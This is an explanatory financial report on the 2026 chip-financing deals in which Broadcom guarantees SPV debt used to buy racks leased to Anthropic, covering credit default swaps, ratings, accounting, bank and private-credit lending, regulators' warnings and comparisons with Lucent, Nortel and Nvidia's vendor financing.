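The CDS price of 132 basis points implies that Broadcom has a 2.2% chance of defaulting each year, or about 10% over five years, assuming creditors would lose 60% in a default. Historically, fewer than 1% of A-rated companies have defaulted within five years. A good part of the price probably reflects factors other than expected default, though investors may have thought Broadcom much riskier than its rating suggests.

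Much of the demand for CDS comes from investors hedging, or offsetting, a risk they already hold. Bank of America warned that lenders to the AI XPV Platform might buy CDS on Broadcom for this purpose, which would widen its bond spreads. A bank with a large guaranteed loan to an SPV relies on Broadcom's guarantee. It may want insurance even if it is happy with the loan, perhaps because its own rules limit how much it can lend against one company's credit.

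Such hedging could move the price a lot. Trading in CDS on seven large technology companies, including Broadcom, averaged just over $9 billion a week in September, or about $1.3 billion per company, according to Hedgeweek's *AI debt concerns fuel surge in credit default swap trading*. If the October deal's senior lenders insured a tenth of their $43.5 billion, they would need to buy as much protection as trades in more than three weeks for the average company in that group. Sellers would probably charge more to provide that much, even if nobody's view of Broadcom's credit risk had changed.

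The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky made a more general version of this argument in December 2025, before either chip deal. In Axios' *How to monitor tech debt that could fuel an AI bubble* (2025), he said that investors in technology bonds "are hedging exposure so they can buy more". On this view, heavy CDS trading is a sign that investors want to buy more AI debt.

Kedrosky's explanation fits part of what happened in 2026. AI-related companies had borrowed an estimated $466 billion by October, compared with $101 billion in the same period of 2025, so their lenders had far more to insure. But weekly trading in the seven companies' CDS more than quadrupled between July and September, much faster than their debt grew. Some buyers must have become more worried or had other reasons to buy. Hedgeweek mentioned share investors who had found CDS cheaper than stock options as protection against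 a fall in technology stocks.

A company's bond spread can also differ from its CDS spread. In S&P Global's *Not All Investment‑Grade Tech Credit Trades the Same* (2026), the spread on Meta's five-year bonds was up to 37 basis points wider than its CDS spread. For Oracle, the difference ranged from 50 basis points in one direction to 18 in the other. The two measures of Broadcom's risk moved 14 basis points apart in August, well within that range, so it would be a mistake to read much into the larger figure alone.

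Large differences between companies are more informative, and investors plainly considered Broadcom much less risky than CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing capacity and has borrowed heavily. CDS on CoreWeave reached about 1,090 basis points in October. Insuring $10 million of its debt cost $1.82 million upfront, plus $125,000 every quarter. On the earlier assumptions, that price implies a yearly chance of default of about 18%.

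Reuters' *Why are credit default swaps unnerving AI investors?* (2026) noted in mid-October that none of the companies whose swap prices had recently risen had defaulted or signalled that it might. Swap prices can rise for months without a default, in which case the sellers of protection keep the fees.

### The share price after the announcement

Shareholders reacted more favorably than bondholders had. Broadcom's shares rose 4.2% on 27 October, the day after the announcement, according to a Fortune figure cited in AiSeek's *Broadcom Arranges $63 Billion Financing for Anthropic Chip Access* (2026). The wider market also rose, led by large AI stocks, so Broadcom's shares would probably have risen somewhat without the deal.

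The size of the rise is another reason for caution. Broadcom's shares traded at around $360 in early October, valuing the company at roughly $1.7 trillion, so a 4.2% rise is worth about $70 billion. That is more than the SPV will spend on chips and far more than Broadcom could earn from selling them. If the deal caused most of the rise, investors must have taken it as a sign that lenders would finance many later orders too.

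Shareholders can reasonably welcome a deal that makes the bonds less safe, because they profit from the extra chip sales and bondholders do not. But Broadcom's shares had fallen by a quarter between 2 June and 8 October, even though analysts raised their forecasts of its earnings per share by just over 20%. The share price fell from 30 times the next year's expected earnings to less than 19 times. Nvidia's multiple fell much less, from about 21 to 16. Investors may have begun to doubt whether profits supported by Broadcom's own credit would last, but the fall could also reflect other worries, such as competition or the loss of a customer.

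### Whether the rating agencies count a guarantee as debt

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. When Bank of America reviewed Broadcom in August, Moody's rated the company A3, and S&P and Fitch rated it A-. These grades are equivalent, and Broadcom would have to fall four steps to lose investment-grade status. All three agencies had a positive outlook on the company, which means they were more likely to raise the rating than to lower it.

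S&P called the June deal credit negative but kept Broadcom's A- rating, because a deal can weaken a company's credit without weakening it enough to change the rating. Bank of America thought the positive outlooks were at risk. The first consequence of further guarantees could therefore be that Broadcom misses an upgrade. That would attract much less attention than a downgrade, but Broadcom's borrowing costs would still be higher than they might have been.

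Credit ratings depend heavily on how an agency counts the guarantees. Bank of America understood that S&P was leaning towards treating them as debt, at least at first, and might use scenario analysis later as the programme grew. This is the bank's account, and S&P could choose a different approach.

Broadcom's debt ratio depends heavily on how the guarantees are counted. Its $64.9 billion of debt is about 0.8 times its expected 2026 earnings on Bank of America's measure, which implies earnings of about $80 billion. Adding the June and October guarantees at their maximums, $72.5 billion in total, would raise the ratio to about 1.7, while adding only the losses in Bank of America's model would leave it close to 0.8.

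A rating agency can avoid overstating or understating the risk of the guarantee by using scenarios to estimate what Broadcom would owe and earn in the same bad year. Treating the full guarantee as debt overstates the risk, because Broadcom may never have to pay and selling the racks would cover part of any claim. But claims would probably come in a slump, when Broadcom was earning less, so counting only an average expected loss is too lenient.

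Moody's, which warned about several such deals in a short period, also described Broadcom as one of the strongest large technology companies, KSL reported. Broadcom gave its second guarantee less than five months after the first, so it has arguably begun to do what Moody's warned about, though two deals may not be enough to change the agency's opinion. As of early December, no agency appears to have announced a change to Broadcom's rating because of the October deal.

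Anthropic's own rating is based on weaker evidence. KBRA rated the company BB+ in June, one step below investment grade, according to the Financial Times report summarised in EconoTimes' *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating as Bloomberg Details $60 Billion Chip Financing* (2026). Anthropic gave KBRA its revenue, an adjusted measure of operating income and an internal forecast for the second quarter, but not its free cash flow, which KBRA estimated. KBRA also used a risk score instead of a full financial model.

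That rating is now out of date. Since June, the IPO should have helped Anthropic's credit, but its commitments to buy computing power have also grown. The Financial Times expected Moody's, S&P and Fitch to rate Anthropic after the listing. Their ratings would help outsiders judge the October deal's junior debt, which Broadcom does not guarantee.

### Why the guarantees can stay off the balance sheet

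Investors can't simply look up the guarantees among Broadcom's debts. Under US accounting rules, a company generally has to include an SPV's debt in its own accounts if it controls the decisions that most affect the SPV's results and stands to bear losses or receive gains that could be significant to the SPV. Broadcom could bear large losses under its guarantees, so whether it must include the debt depends mainly on whether it controls those decisions.

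The SPV has few important decisions to make unless Anthropic defaults on its rent. After a default, Broadcom would have some influence over those decisions, because the June deal gives it the right to take over the lease or have the racks sold. Bank of America therefore had reason to suggest that investors and rating agencies might press Broadcom on whether the liabilities belonged on its balance sheet. The case for putting them there is weaker for the October deal, unless its contract contains a similar right.

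Even if the SPV's debt stays off Broadcom's balance sheet, a guarantor generally has to record the guarantee's fair value as a liability from the start, however unlikely it thinks a payment is. That value can be a small fraction of the $29 billion that Broadcom could owe. With a 15% chance that Anthropic defaults within five years, and a loss of $2.9 billion if it does, the expected cost of the June guarantee would be a little over $400 million. The interest rates suggest a higher ceiling of about $2.5 billion, which is the saving from a rate 2.75 percentage points lower on $30 billion of debt repaid evenly over five years.

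The liability can also reduce the revenue Broadcom reports. When a seller guarantees part of a deal, accounting rules generally treat some of the price as payment for the guarantee, which the seller can't count as revenue from the goods. Broadcom should therefore report slightly less revenue from its chip sales to the SPVs than it receives for them. At the values above, the adjustment would be between 1% and 7% of the June deal. This would address only a small part of the critics' complaint, because they object to the sales that the guarantee makes possible, and Broadcom would still record those sales.

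Investors should learn more from the notes to the accounts than from the balance sheet. A guarantor has to explain what it has promised, what would trigger a payment, the most it could owe and what it could recover from collateral. Broadcom's filing of 27 October falls under a rule with similar requirements. None of these rules requires a company to estimate its losses in a slump.

Industry totals are therefore rough. One estimate puts this kind of support at about $70 billion across Nvidia, Broadcom and Meta. Broadcom's two guarantees alone have limits of about $72.5 billion, so the estimate must either leave out the October deal or count less than the maximum. If it leaves out the October deal, adding that guarantee would bring the total to nearly $115 billion, more than 60% of it from Broadcom.

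## How banks and private credit funds share the debt

Banks and private credit funds usually compete to make large loans, but they shared the October deal. The banks took the part that Broadcom guarantees, and Blackstone led the part without that guarantee. According to 董, The Wall Street Journal described the deal as the first in which the two kinds of lender had worked together on AI infrastructure at this scale.

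The division suits both. Banks fund much of their lending with deposits, and regulators require them to hold more capital against riskier loans, so they favour well-secured debt even at a low interest rate. Private credit funds invest money that pension funds, insurers and wealthy individuals have often agreed not to withdraw for years. Those investors expect higher returns than guaranteed debt usually pays.

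### The final weekend of talks

The companies' joint announcement describes the finished deal but not the negotiations. Accounts of the talks come mainly from The Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg, which relied on unnamed sources.

According to 董, the Journal reported that some of the banks considered leaving in the weeks before 26 October. Interest rates had risen, AI debt had become riskier, and these banks thought the deal paid too little for the risk. Hock Tan spoke to bank executives over the last weekend. He agreed to a higher interest rate and stronger protection against losses, and the banks stayed.

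It is unclear which banks wavered. Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley had begun offering parts of the senior loans to other banks on 5 October, according to 李's Wallstreetcn article *创纪录AI芯片融资启动分销*. The banks that wavered may therefore have been newcomers. Other lenders could probably have replaced a newcomer, but losing a lead bank might have ended the deal.

It is also unclear what extra protection Tan offered. In August, Bloomberg's sources expected Broadcom to guarantee only part of the senior debt, but by 5 October 李 was describing a guarantee on all of it. The full guarantee therefore seems to predate the final weekend, and Tan's late concession was probably a change to its terms. He may have accepted a higher percentage in the guarantee formula or promised to pay sooner after a default. Broadcom's filing gives the final formula, but no public source shows how it changed during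 the talks.

Tan negotiated the higher interest rate, but the SPV has to pay it out of Anthropic's rent. Before repayments begin, each extra quarter of a percentage point on $43.5 billion would add about $109 million a year in interest. If Anthropic had already agreed to a fixed rent, Broadcom may have had to absorb the cost, perhaps by charging less for the chips, but the announced terms do not cover this.

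The banks had other reasons to stay. Morgan Stanley was working on Anthropic's IPO, and any bank that left the deal might have hurt its chances of future business with Anthropic or Broadcom. Some banks nearly left anyway, which suggests they considered the original terms well below the going rate.

### Who loses first

Broadcom and the lenders confirmed in their announcement which firms arranged each part of the debt and that the guarantee equals the first-lien debt. Unnamed people provided the amounts.

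| Part of the debt | Reported amount | Lenders | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lien | $42 billion to $43.5 billion | Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and other banks | Yes |
| Second lien, committed | $9 billion | Blackstone's funds | No |
| Second lien, remainder | $9 billion to $10.5 billion | Investors that Blackstone brings in | No |

The lower amounts probably date from early October, when Bloomberg described a $60 billion package of $42 billion in senior debt and $18 billion in junior debt, according to The American Bazaar. Senior debt makes up about 70% of both that package and the final deal, so the lenders seem to have increased senior and junior debt by similar proportions.

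The junior lenders bear the first losses after a default, which Blackstone's funds and the other investors would presumably share in proportion to what they had lent. Broadcom's guarantee comes next, so the banks lose principal only if Broadcom cannot pay or if the guarantee's formula covers less than they are owed. They might still have to wait months for their money, because Broadcom's payment depends on how much the racks sell for.

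Blackstone plans to provide its $9 billion through several of its funds, according to 钛媒体's *博通筹集600亿美元，用于为Anthropic供应芯片*. Investors in those funds would therefore bear most of any loss, while Blackstone's own shareholders would lose mainly through lower fees. The $9 billion is about 0.6% of the money Blackstone manages, but a single fund's portion could be a much larger share of that fund's assets. How the money is split among the funds is not public.

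The remaining $10.5 billion of the second lien is the least certain part of the financing because it had no publicly known lender when the companies announced the deal. The Journal reported that the banks had underwritten the senior loans. Those loans and Blackstone's $9 billion bring the firm commitments to about $52.5 billion, based on Reuters' figures.

The banks have a strong interest in the SPV raising all the junior debt. If it does, senior loans will pay for 69% of the purchase. If it raised only Blackstone's share and could still draw all the senior loans, they would pay for 83%, nearly as much as in the June deal. The loan contracts may prevent this by requiring the SPV to draw both kinds of debt together. If they do, a shortfall in junior debt would mean that the SPV buys fewer racks or Anthropic pays for some in cash.

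In the June deal, Atlas SP Partners, a lending business owned by Apollo, put in $800 million of equity and is the SPV's effective owner, according to 鲍 in *AI天量募资不断！华尔街“大秀财技”，投资者热情响应*. Atlas would lose that money before even the junior lenders lost anything. But the equity is only about 2% of the cost of the racks, so it protects the junior lenders very little. The October announcement does not name an owner or mention any equity.

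The lenders also had to consider Anthropic's right to pay rent to Broadcom with convertible notes. 李 reported that the terms shown to investors in October mentioned this right. That is some evidence that Anthropic could use the notes to cover rent on the SPV's racks, with Broadcom or a financing partner paying the lenders in cash. But the arrangers may have mentioned the notes only because issuing them would add to Anthropic's debts.

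### Selling the loans on

A bank that arranges a very large loan usually sells parts of it to other lenders, a process called syndication, to limit what it can lose on one borrower and to free capital for new loans. If the three lead banks split the $43.5 billion equally, each would begin with $14.5 billion. If 12 other banks then took $1.5 billion each, each lead bank's share would fall to $8.5 billion.

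*600亿美元，AI最大芯片融资曝光，华尔街银团豪赌* (中新经纬, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that this stage had begun. It started three weeks before the deal was public, so the lead banks could learn what other banks thought of the terms while the terms could still be changed. The resistance they met may be why Tan resumed negotiations.

The banks then plan to pass about half of the senior debt to bond investors. Bloomberg reported that they would sell about $21 billion of investment-grade bonds as early as the first quarter of 2027, according to 董, while the Journal put the amount at about $22 billion. The bonds would last around five years and repay the principal in instalments. Broadcom's A- credit rating makes such a sale possible, because many insurers and bond funds can buy little or nothing below investment grade.

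The banks want to wait until Broadcom has delivered chips before they sell bonds. Anthropic starts paying rent only after delivery, so bonds sold earlier would not yet be backed by rent. Investors in the June deal faced a similar delay, as they could trade each part of the debt only once the SPV had drawn it, according to 金融界's *博通(AVGO.US)创纪录350亿美元AI融资落地！华尔街大行入场，史上最大私募信贷资产开售* (2026).

A sale in the first quarter looks ambitious. The bonds would replace almost half of the first-lien debt, and if chip deliveries ran evenly through 2027, the SPV would take about six months to draw that much senior debt. Unless chips arrived faster, the banks would have to sell the bonds in stages or raise money before the SPV needed it. Bloomberg reported that the size and date would depend on the market. By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the sale had begun.

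Blackstone has to find buyers for the rest of the junior debt. 李 reported that the arrangers considered waiting until after Anthropic's IPO, because junior lenders rely on Anthropic's credit and would want to see its accounts. Anthropic has since published its accounts and listed its shares, so that reason no longer applies.

A bank can also keep a loan and pay someone else to take on part of the risk. By early 2026, at least two firms had tried to assemble baskets of credit derivatives on technology companies, The Edge Singapore reported. Citadel Securities, a trading firm, had begun dealing in two baskets of bonds from the largest cloud companies. A bank could use such baskets to offset losses from a general fall in the value of technology debt, but they would help little if only Broadcom got into trouble.

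### If interest rates rise before the sale

Until they sell the bonds, the banks bear the risk that borrowing costs will rise because, according to the Journal, they promised a ceiling on the loan's interest rate. If bond investors demand a higher rate, the banks must either sell the debt for less than its face value or keep it. The level of the ceiling is not public.

Suppose the ceiling is 6% and similar bonds yield 7% by the time of the sale. An investor who can earn 7% elsewhere won't pay full price for a bond that pays 6%. On $100 of debt repaid in five equal yearly instalments, the interest falls short by $1 in the first year, when the whole $100 is outstanding, by 80 cents in the second, when $80 is outstanding, and then by 60, 40 and 20 cents.

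The shortfall totals $3. Much of it would come years from now, so it is worth about $2.57 today, and the investor would offer $97.43 for the bond. On $21 billion of bonds, the banks would lose about $540 million.

Repaying the principal in instalments limits the banks' loss. If the SPV instead repaid it all at the end of the fifth year, the shortfall would be $1 every year. The price would fall to about $95.90 and the banks would lose about $860 million.

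The loss would be smaller if the banks had set the ceiling above market yields. If similar bonds yielded 5.5% when the banks agreed to the 6% ceiling, a rise of one percentage point would take yields only half a point above the ceiling, and the loss would be about $270 million.

These sums help explain why some banks wanted better pay. If the banks earned a 1% fee on the bonds, or $210 million, a rise in yields to just 0.4 points or so above the ceiling would wipe it out. The actual fees are not public. A one-point rise within a few months is quite possible, since the price of insuring Broadcom's debt rose by almost that much between early June and early October.

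Banks can protect themselves against part of this risk. For example, they can bet against Treasuries, which makes money if government bond yields rise. Protecting against a wider credit spread on Broadcom's debt is harder because few investors sell that insurance in such large amounts.

Some banks might keep the loans rather than sell them at a loss, 董 reported. They would then earn less than the market rate for years and have less capital for new lending. They would also keep the risk that the bond sale was supposed to reduce.

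### Signs of a saturated market

The bond sale depends on investors who have already bought a great deal of AI debt. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft issued $159 billion of bonds from the start of 2026 to early June, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025 and $17 billion in 2024, according to 鲍.

*美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026) gives Federal Reserve figures for a wider group of borrowers. Debt issued to pay for advanced computing passed $680 billion by October, more than five times the total for 2023. This debt made up about 31% of new investment-grade bonds from non-financial companies, up from less than 6% in 2023.

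The planned $21 billion would add only about 3% to the Fed's total. But it would be a very large sale for one borrower, and many of the likely buyers already own a lot of similar debt.

Banks also had limited capacity for new loans. According to 董, the Journal reported that many had not yet sold AI loans they had agreed to make earlier. Some sold loans at a discount to free up capital. For example, a bank that sells a $1 billion loan for 97 cents on the dollar loses $30 million but gets $970 million to lend again. Other banks kept their loans, which left them less able to join new deals. Bloomberg found that asset managers were also growing less willing to buy more AI debt.

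Morgan Stanley had trouble selling a much smaller amount of debt, about $300 million of bonds backed by a data centre in Kansas City, known as Project Blitz, which the AI computing start-up Lambda runs. Debt fund managers told the Journal that the bank had roughly doubled the yield on offer and still found few buyers.

This is a bad sign for the October deal's junior debt, which also depends on a young AI company paying its rent, though Anthropic is far larger than Lambda. It is much weaker evidence about the planned bonds, because their buyers could also rely on Broadcom. The price of the June deal's debt is a better guide to those bonds. Banks traded parts of that debt in July at 100 to 100.5 cents on the dollar, 金融界 reported. But insuring Broadcom's debt against default became considerably more expensive over the next three months.

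The Journal reported in late October that Apollo had still not finished selling some of the debt from the June deal to investors. An Apollo spokesperson said the firm had distributed all of it. Neither account included figures.

Earlier reports fit either account. By June, the arrangers had placed roughly half of the $35 billion with other investors, according to a report carried by Communications Today. Apollo was still offering debt to institutions in late July and had three months after that to sell the rest, so the Journal's sources may have been out of date. Or Apollo may count debt held by its own funds and insurance company as distributed, while the Journal's sources may count only sales to outsiders.

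Broadcom guaranteed about 87% of the June debt, so the importance of the dispute depends on which part, if any, was hard to sell. If Apollo struggled to sell even the guaranteed part, the banks could also struggle to sell their own bonds, but if only the junior part sold slowly, Blackstone would have more reason to worry than the banks. Apollo's denial deserves some weight because the company made it on the record and knows what it holds, though it also has an obvious reason to deny that the debt is hard to sell.

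Banks and loan investors seem to have tightened their terms for AI borrowers in November, even when a large cloud company guaranteed repayment, after technology shares fell and data centres met political opposition. This account comes from a Reuters report relayed in *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026), an article from The Culled Criterion, a site that uses AI to help write its news. A guarantee from Broadcom may therefore do less to attract buyers in 2027 than it did in June.

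The trouble had not spread to corporate debt in general. According to the Fed's November assessment, spreads on investment-grade bonds had changed little since its previous report, and spreads on riskier bonds had risen slightly. Investors still had money to lend but were becoming more selective about AI.

### Insurers, pension funds and bond funds

When a bank sells a loan, the buyer takes on the risk. Much of the June deal's debt went to institutions that invest other people's savings. The buyers of its $24 billion of A2 notes included Athene, an Apollo-owned insurer, according to 鲍. Athene sells annuities, which pay people a regular income in retirement. Apollo arranged the debt and owned both the borrower, through Atlas, and one of the lenders.

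If one of Athene's investments fails, Athene still owes annuity holders the promised income, and its own capital absorbs the loss. That income would be at risk only if losses across many investments exhausted Athene's capital. Broadcom also guarantees the A2 notes, so they are among the safer ways for an insurer to invest in AI.

Other insurers and mutual funds can buy the June debt in the 144A market, where companies may sell securities to large institutions without registering them for public sale. Ordinary savers can't trade there directly but may own the debt through a fund. The bonds planned for 2027 would probably reach many more savers, because the banks intend to sell them in the main market for investment-grade company debt.

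Pension funds are more likely to hold the October deal's junior debt, through the private credit funds they invest in. A pension fund would normally have only a small share of its money in any one Blackstone fund, so even if the whole $9 billion were lost, its members would lose little. But the same pension fund might also own shares in Broadcom and Anthropic and the bonds of several cloud companies, and all of these would probably lose value in the same slump.

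These investors would react differently to bad news. Most of what a pension fund or life insurer owes is due years from now, so it can usually wait for a bond to be repaid even when its market price falls. Mutual fund investors can withdraw at short notice, which may force the fund to sell at a low price and push prices down for other holders.

Some private credit funds were already under this kind of pressure. 樊, citing the Fed's assessment, reported that business development companies, US funds that lend mostly to smaller businesses, had fallen in price and were limiting withdrawals, while investors took out more money than they put in. The largest life insurers still had high borrowing relative to their capital by historical standards. A heavily indebted insurer has less room to absorb losses, even on investments it can hold for years.

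Banks can also take back part of the risk by lending to the credit funds. Suppose a fund buys $100 million of the October deal's junior debt, using $60 million from its investors and $40 million borrowed from a bank. If the debt becomes worthless, the investors lose their $60 million, and the bank can recover its $40 million only from the fund's other assets. It is unclear whether the funds in the October deal borrow this way.

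### Official warnings about AI debt

The Federal Reserve tried to measure the banks' total exposure in its *Financial Stability Report* of 13 November 2026. The largest US bank holding companies had close to $1 trillion in exposure, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). The total covers exposure to large technology companies, data-centre developers, special-purpose entities, private credit vehicles, and utilities involved in financing AI computing.

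That figure measures what banks have at stake, not their expected losses. It mixes very different risks, since a loan to a profitable technology company is much safer than one to a new data-centre developer. 樊 reported that the Fed considered the banking system sound overall, with capital close to record levels, but noted that banks still had large unrealised losses on fixed-rate assets. If interest rates rose further, those losses would grow at the same time as any loss on the October deal's planned bonds.

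The Fed also looked at leases, contracts and guarantees that companies do not report as debt. Seven technology companies had about $3 trillion of them, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). This was nearly four times the roughly $800 billion of debt on their balance sheets, and it had grown faster. Like the rating agencies' totals, the $3 trillion is a poor guide to likely losses, but a lender who looked only at reported debt would miss most of what these companies have promised to pay.

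In its assessment, the Fed described a practice similar to the October deal. GPU makers often guarantee the resale value of chips used as collateral, and often buy shares in the customer too. The Fed thought this could create "circular financing" and leave the chip makers far more exposed to a downturn than their balance sheets suggest. Broadcom sells a different kind of chip, but it has guaranteed the value of Anthropic's racks and agreed to accept notes that can convert into Anthropic shares. The Fed was describing the practice in general and did not estimate what Broadcom could lose.

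The people the Fed surveyed about risks to the financial system mentioned AI more often than anything else. Their concerns included high share prices, cyberattacks and complicated ways of financing AI. But they thought cyberattacks and government debt could do the most severe damage.

The same month, the European Central Bank (ECB) wrote in the foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that circular financing "is making intrinsic demand hard to gauge". For a bank that lends against Anthropic's rent, this uncertainty matters more than the circularity itself, because Anthropic's customers ultimately pay the rent. The ECB also found that AI's need for outside money was increasingly linking different parts of the financial markets. It considered investment funds vulnerable if many investors withdrew at once, but found that insurers and pension funds had so far coped with rising yields.

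The October deal's $43.5 billion in senior loans equals about 4% of the Fed's figure for the banks' total exposure, and the SPV had probably drawn little or none of the money by November. If a slump were deep enough to stop both Anthropic and Broadcom from paying, the banks would probably already have lost more on other AI borrowers, many of which have no guarantor as strong as Broadcom.

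## Earlier and parallel cases of sellers financing customers

In the late 1990s, makers of telephone and internet equipment lent billions of dollars to their customers, many of which went bankrupt within about two years of one another. These loans are some of the best evidence of what can happen to a seller that finances its buyers during a boom. Nvidia, Google and Meta have recently made promises that look more like Broadcom's, but those promises have not been through a slump.

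### Lucent and Nortel

In the late 1990s, new companies were building networks across the United States to compete with the established telephone operators. They had to buy equipment before they had many subscribers. Lucent, formerly AT&T's equipment business, and its Canadian rival Nortel offered them credit. A new company would draw on a credit line from Lucent to buy Lucent's equipment, and Lucent would record the sale. The company would repay the loan later with subscribers' payments or money raised from investors.

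State of AI's *Nvidia Wants Wall Street to Underwrite GPUs Like Toll Roads* (2026) compared Nvidia's financing plan, not Broadcom's deals, to this period. The telecom loans are useful context for Broadcom's deals.

By 30 September 2000, Lucent had promised its customers up to about $6.7 billion of credit, according to the annual report quoted in the *Lucent Technologies Research Report*, an investor's notes on the company. That was roughly a fifth of Lucent's sales that year, which were about $34 billion. Other figures differ, probably because they cover different dates or kinds of support. eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires* put Lucent's commitments for 2000 at $5.7 billion, while Treasury & Risk (2002) reported that Lucent's vendor financing had grown to more than $8 billion before the company cut it back. Nortel had committed $4.1 billion at the end of 2000, or about 14% of its annual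 sales of roughly $30 billion.

Small operators were among the first to fail. Nortel extended $150 million of credit to one, NETtel, which filed for bankruptcy in October 2000. By December, the highest bid for all NETtel's assets was $21.4 million, or 14 cents for each dollar of Nortel's credit. Nortel's recovery rate may have been higher if NETtel had not drawn the full amount, or lower if Nortel had to share the proceeds with other creditors. Cisco, another equipment maker, had extended $180 million to ICG Communications, which also went bankrupt. Winstar, a much larger customer of Lucent's, filed for bankruptcy in April 2001.

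The sellers responded by lending less. Nortel's commitments fell by almost a third in three months, to $2.8 billion at the end of March 2001. Lucent's revenue for the last quarter of 2000 was $5.84 billion, down 26% from a year earlier, and its chief financial officer, Deborah Hopkins, listed a more selective vendor financing programme among the causes, InternetNews reported. She also mentioned a reorganised sales force and Lucent's decision to turn down unprofitable business, so the effect of tighter credit alone is unclear. Still, her explanation supports the critics' main point about vendor financing, that some demand disappears when the seller stops lending.

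Lucent soon needed credit itself. In early 2001 it arranged $6.5 billion of new financing, which analysts thought might help it keep its investment-grade rating, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lucent Secures $6.5 Billion in New Financing*. Its shares had fallen about 77% in 2000, and it planned to cut about 10,000 jobs.

Lucent set aside $2.2 billion for bad debts and customer financing in its 2001 financial year and another $1.3 billion in 2002, mostly for loans and commitments from earlier years. It recovered a net $223 million in 2003. The $3.5 billion of provisions equals 44% of the financing Lucent had promised if the total was $8 billion, or 52% if it was $6.7 billion. This is only a rough loss rate, and it is too high in one respect because the provisions include some ordinary unpaid bills. But customers had not drawn all the credit, so Lucent lost a larger share of the money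 it actually lent.

Over the same two years, Lucent also recorded $12.5 billion of charges for restructuring and for assets that had lost value, more than three times its provisions for bad debts and customer financing. Many of its customers had stopped buying, including some that had never borrowed from it.

Lucent made real loans for real equipment, but some of the sales it reported were doubtful. US securities regulators later accused Lucent employees of making side agreements with customers and hiding them from the company's accountants. In one case, they said, Lucent improperly recorded a $125 million software sale to Winstar at the end of its 2000 financial year. Nobody has made a comparable accusation about the October deal.

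### Nvidia's $500 billion programme

The Information wrote in June that Broadcom was following Nvidia in using vendor financing to speed up chip sales. After the October deal, 杨 wrote in *四大华尔街巨头630亿美元豪掷Anthropic算力，博通为芯片残值托底* that Broadcom aimed to challenge Nvidia directly, and mentioned the large financing programme Nvidia had announced in August.

On 10 August 2026, Nvidia said it would work with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. *Nvidia taps Wall Street for $500 billion funding commitment* (Brush, King and Gillespie, 2026) reports that SPVs would borrow from outside investors, buy computing equipment and lease it to Nvidia's customers. A single SPV might borrow tens of billions of dollars, with the equipment as collateral. The October deal had much the same structure.

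The $500 billion was a target, and lenders had not promised the money. Nvidia said in its quarterly report that it had signed only memorandums of understanding, which might not lead to final agreements. Executives also said that many deals already under way would count towards the total, so the programme may add much less than $500 billion in new lending.

Nvidia may back some of the debt. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, wrote that the company might provide residual value support "for up to 25% of an opportunity" and would decide project by project. Babu and Binnie (2026) described this in *Nvidia partners with Wall Street giants to raise $500 billion* as an option to back as much as $125 billion, or 25% of the potential deals.

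*AI chip financing*, from the law firm Pinsent Masons, instead describes the 25% as a guarantee by Nvidia that the chips will keep at least a quarter of their original value during the lease. Under this reading, Nvidia would pay only if their value fell below that floor.

The difference matters to lenders. Suppose an SPV borrows $100 to buy chips, and the customer defaults when the SPV still owes $80. If the chips sell for $40, the lenders are $40 short. If the 25% is a share of the project, Nvidia could pay them $25, reducing their loss to $15. If it is a floor on the chips' value, Nvidia pays nothing, because the chips sold for more than $25, and the lenders lose the full $40. If the chips sell for $10 instead, Nvidia would pay $25 on the first reading and $15 on the second.

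Reuters' $125 billion figure cannot settle the question, because Nvidia's maximum payment would be about a quarter of the cost on either reading. Huang's wording is the best guide. He applied the percentage to "an opportunity", not to the chips' value, and Nvidia similarly refers in its quarterly report to support for a portion of specific projects. The 25% is therefore most likely the maximum share of a project that Nvidia will back, though it is still unclear whether that means a share of the project's full cost or only of its debt.

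On this reading, Nvidia covers a much smaller share than Broadcom's 84% in the June deal and 69% in the October deal. Nvidia itself described its support, in general terms, as substantially lower than in other computing financing arrangements.

A smaller guarantee can still be more likely to cost its guarantor money. In the October deal, junior lenders would take losses before Broadcom, but Nvidia has not said whether other investors would do the same for it. If an SPV owed $80 after a year and the chips sold for $60, as Bank of America assumed for Broadcom's chips, a guarantor that took the first losses would pay the whole $20 shortfall, while Broadcom would pay nothing on the October terms.

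Nvidia argues that its chips are safer collateral because many companies can use them and new software keeps improving old hardware. It noted that customers still rent the A100, a chip from 2020. The price of renting the newer H100 for a year rose 38%, from about $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Bank of America, by contrast, assumed that Broadcom's chips would lose 20% of their value each year. But the H100's price rose during a shortage, and lenders need to know what Nvidia's chips would fetch in a slump. Banks and investors seemed to value the chips less than Nvidia did, according to Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026).

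### Nvidia's other guarantees

Nvidia also supports its customers outside the programme. In August 2026, it guaranteed leases on data centres that SB Energy, part of the Japanese group SoftBank, is building in Ohio for OpenAI. Nvidia capped the guarantee at $105 billion, after reports in July of talks about as much as $250 billion. It covers defined parts of OpenAI's rent and power payments under 20-year leases for about 4.25 gigawatts of capacity. The guarantee takes effect in stages as the nine data centres open, and it ends early if OpenAI earns a good enough credit rating. With limited exceptions, the site will use only Nvidia's equipment.

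Broadcom guarantees debt on the chips it sells, whereas in Ohio Nvidia guarantees rent on the buildings that will hold its chips. Nvidia can therefore sell several generations of chips to the same site, but it is also tied to OpenAI for much longer than the five years that Broadcom depends on Anthropic's rent.

Nvidia can afford larger promises than Broadcom. At the pace of its May quarter, Broadcom would need almost 21 months to generate enough cash to cover the maximums on its two guarantees. Nvidia's operations generated $74.4 billion of cash in the first half of its 2027 financial year. At that pace, it would need about eight and a half months to generate $105 billion, though it has made other promises too.

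One of those is closer to what critics mean by circular financing. Some smaller cloud companies buy Nvidia's equipment, and Nvidia promises to rent computing capacity from them, typically for six years. The cloud companies can take the capacity back whenever another customer offers more. Nvidia had committed $36 billion in this way by 26 July 2026. Broadcom pays only after a default, but Nvidia has to pay for this capacity whenever the cloud companies can't find enough other customers, so it can in effect become the customer for its own chips.

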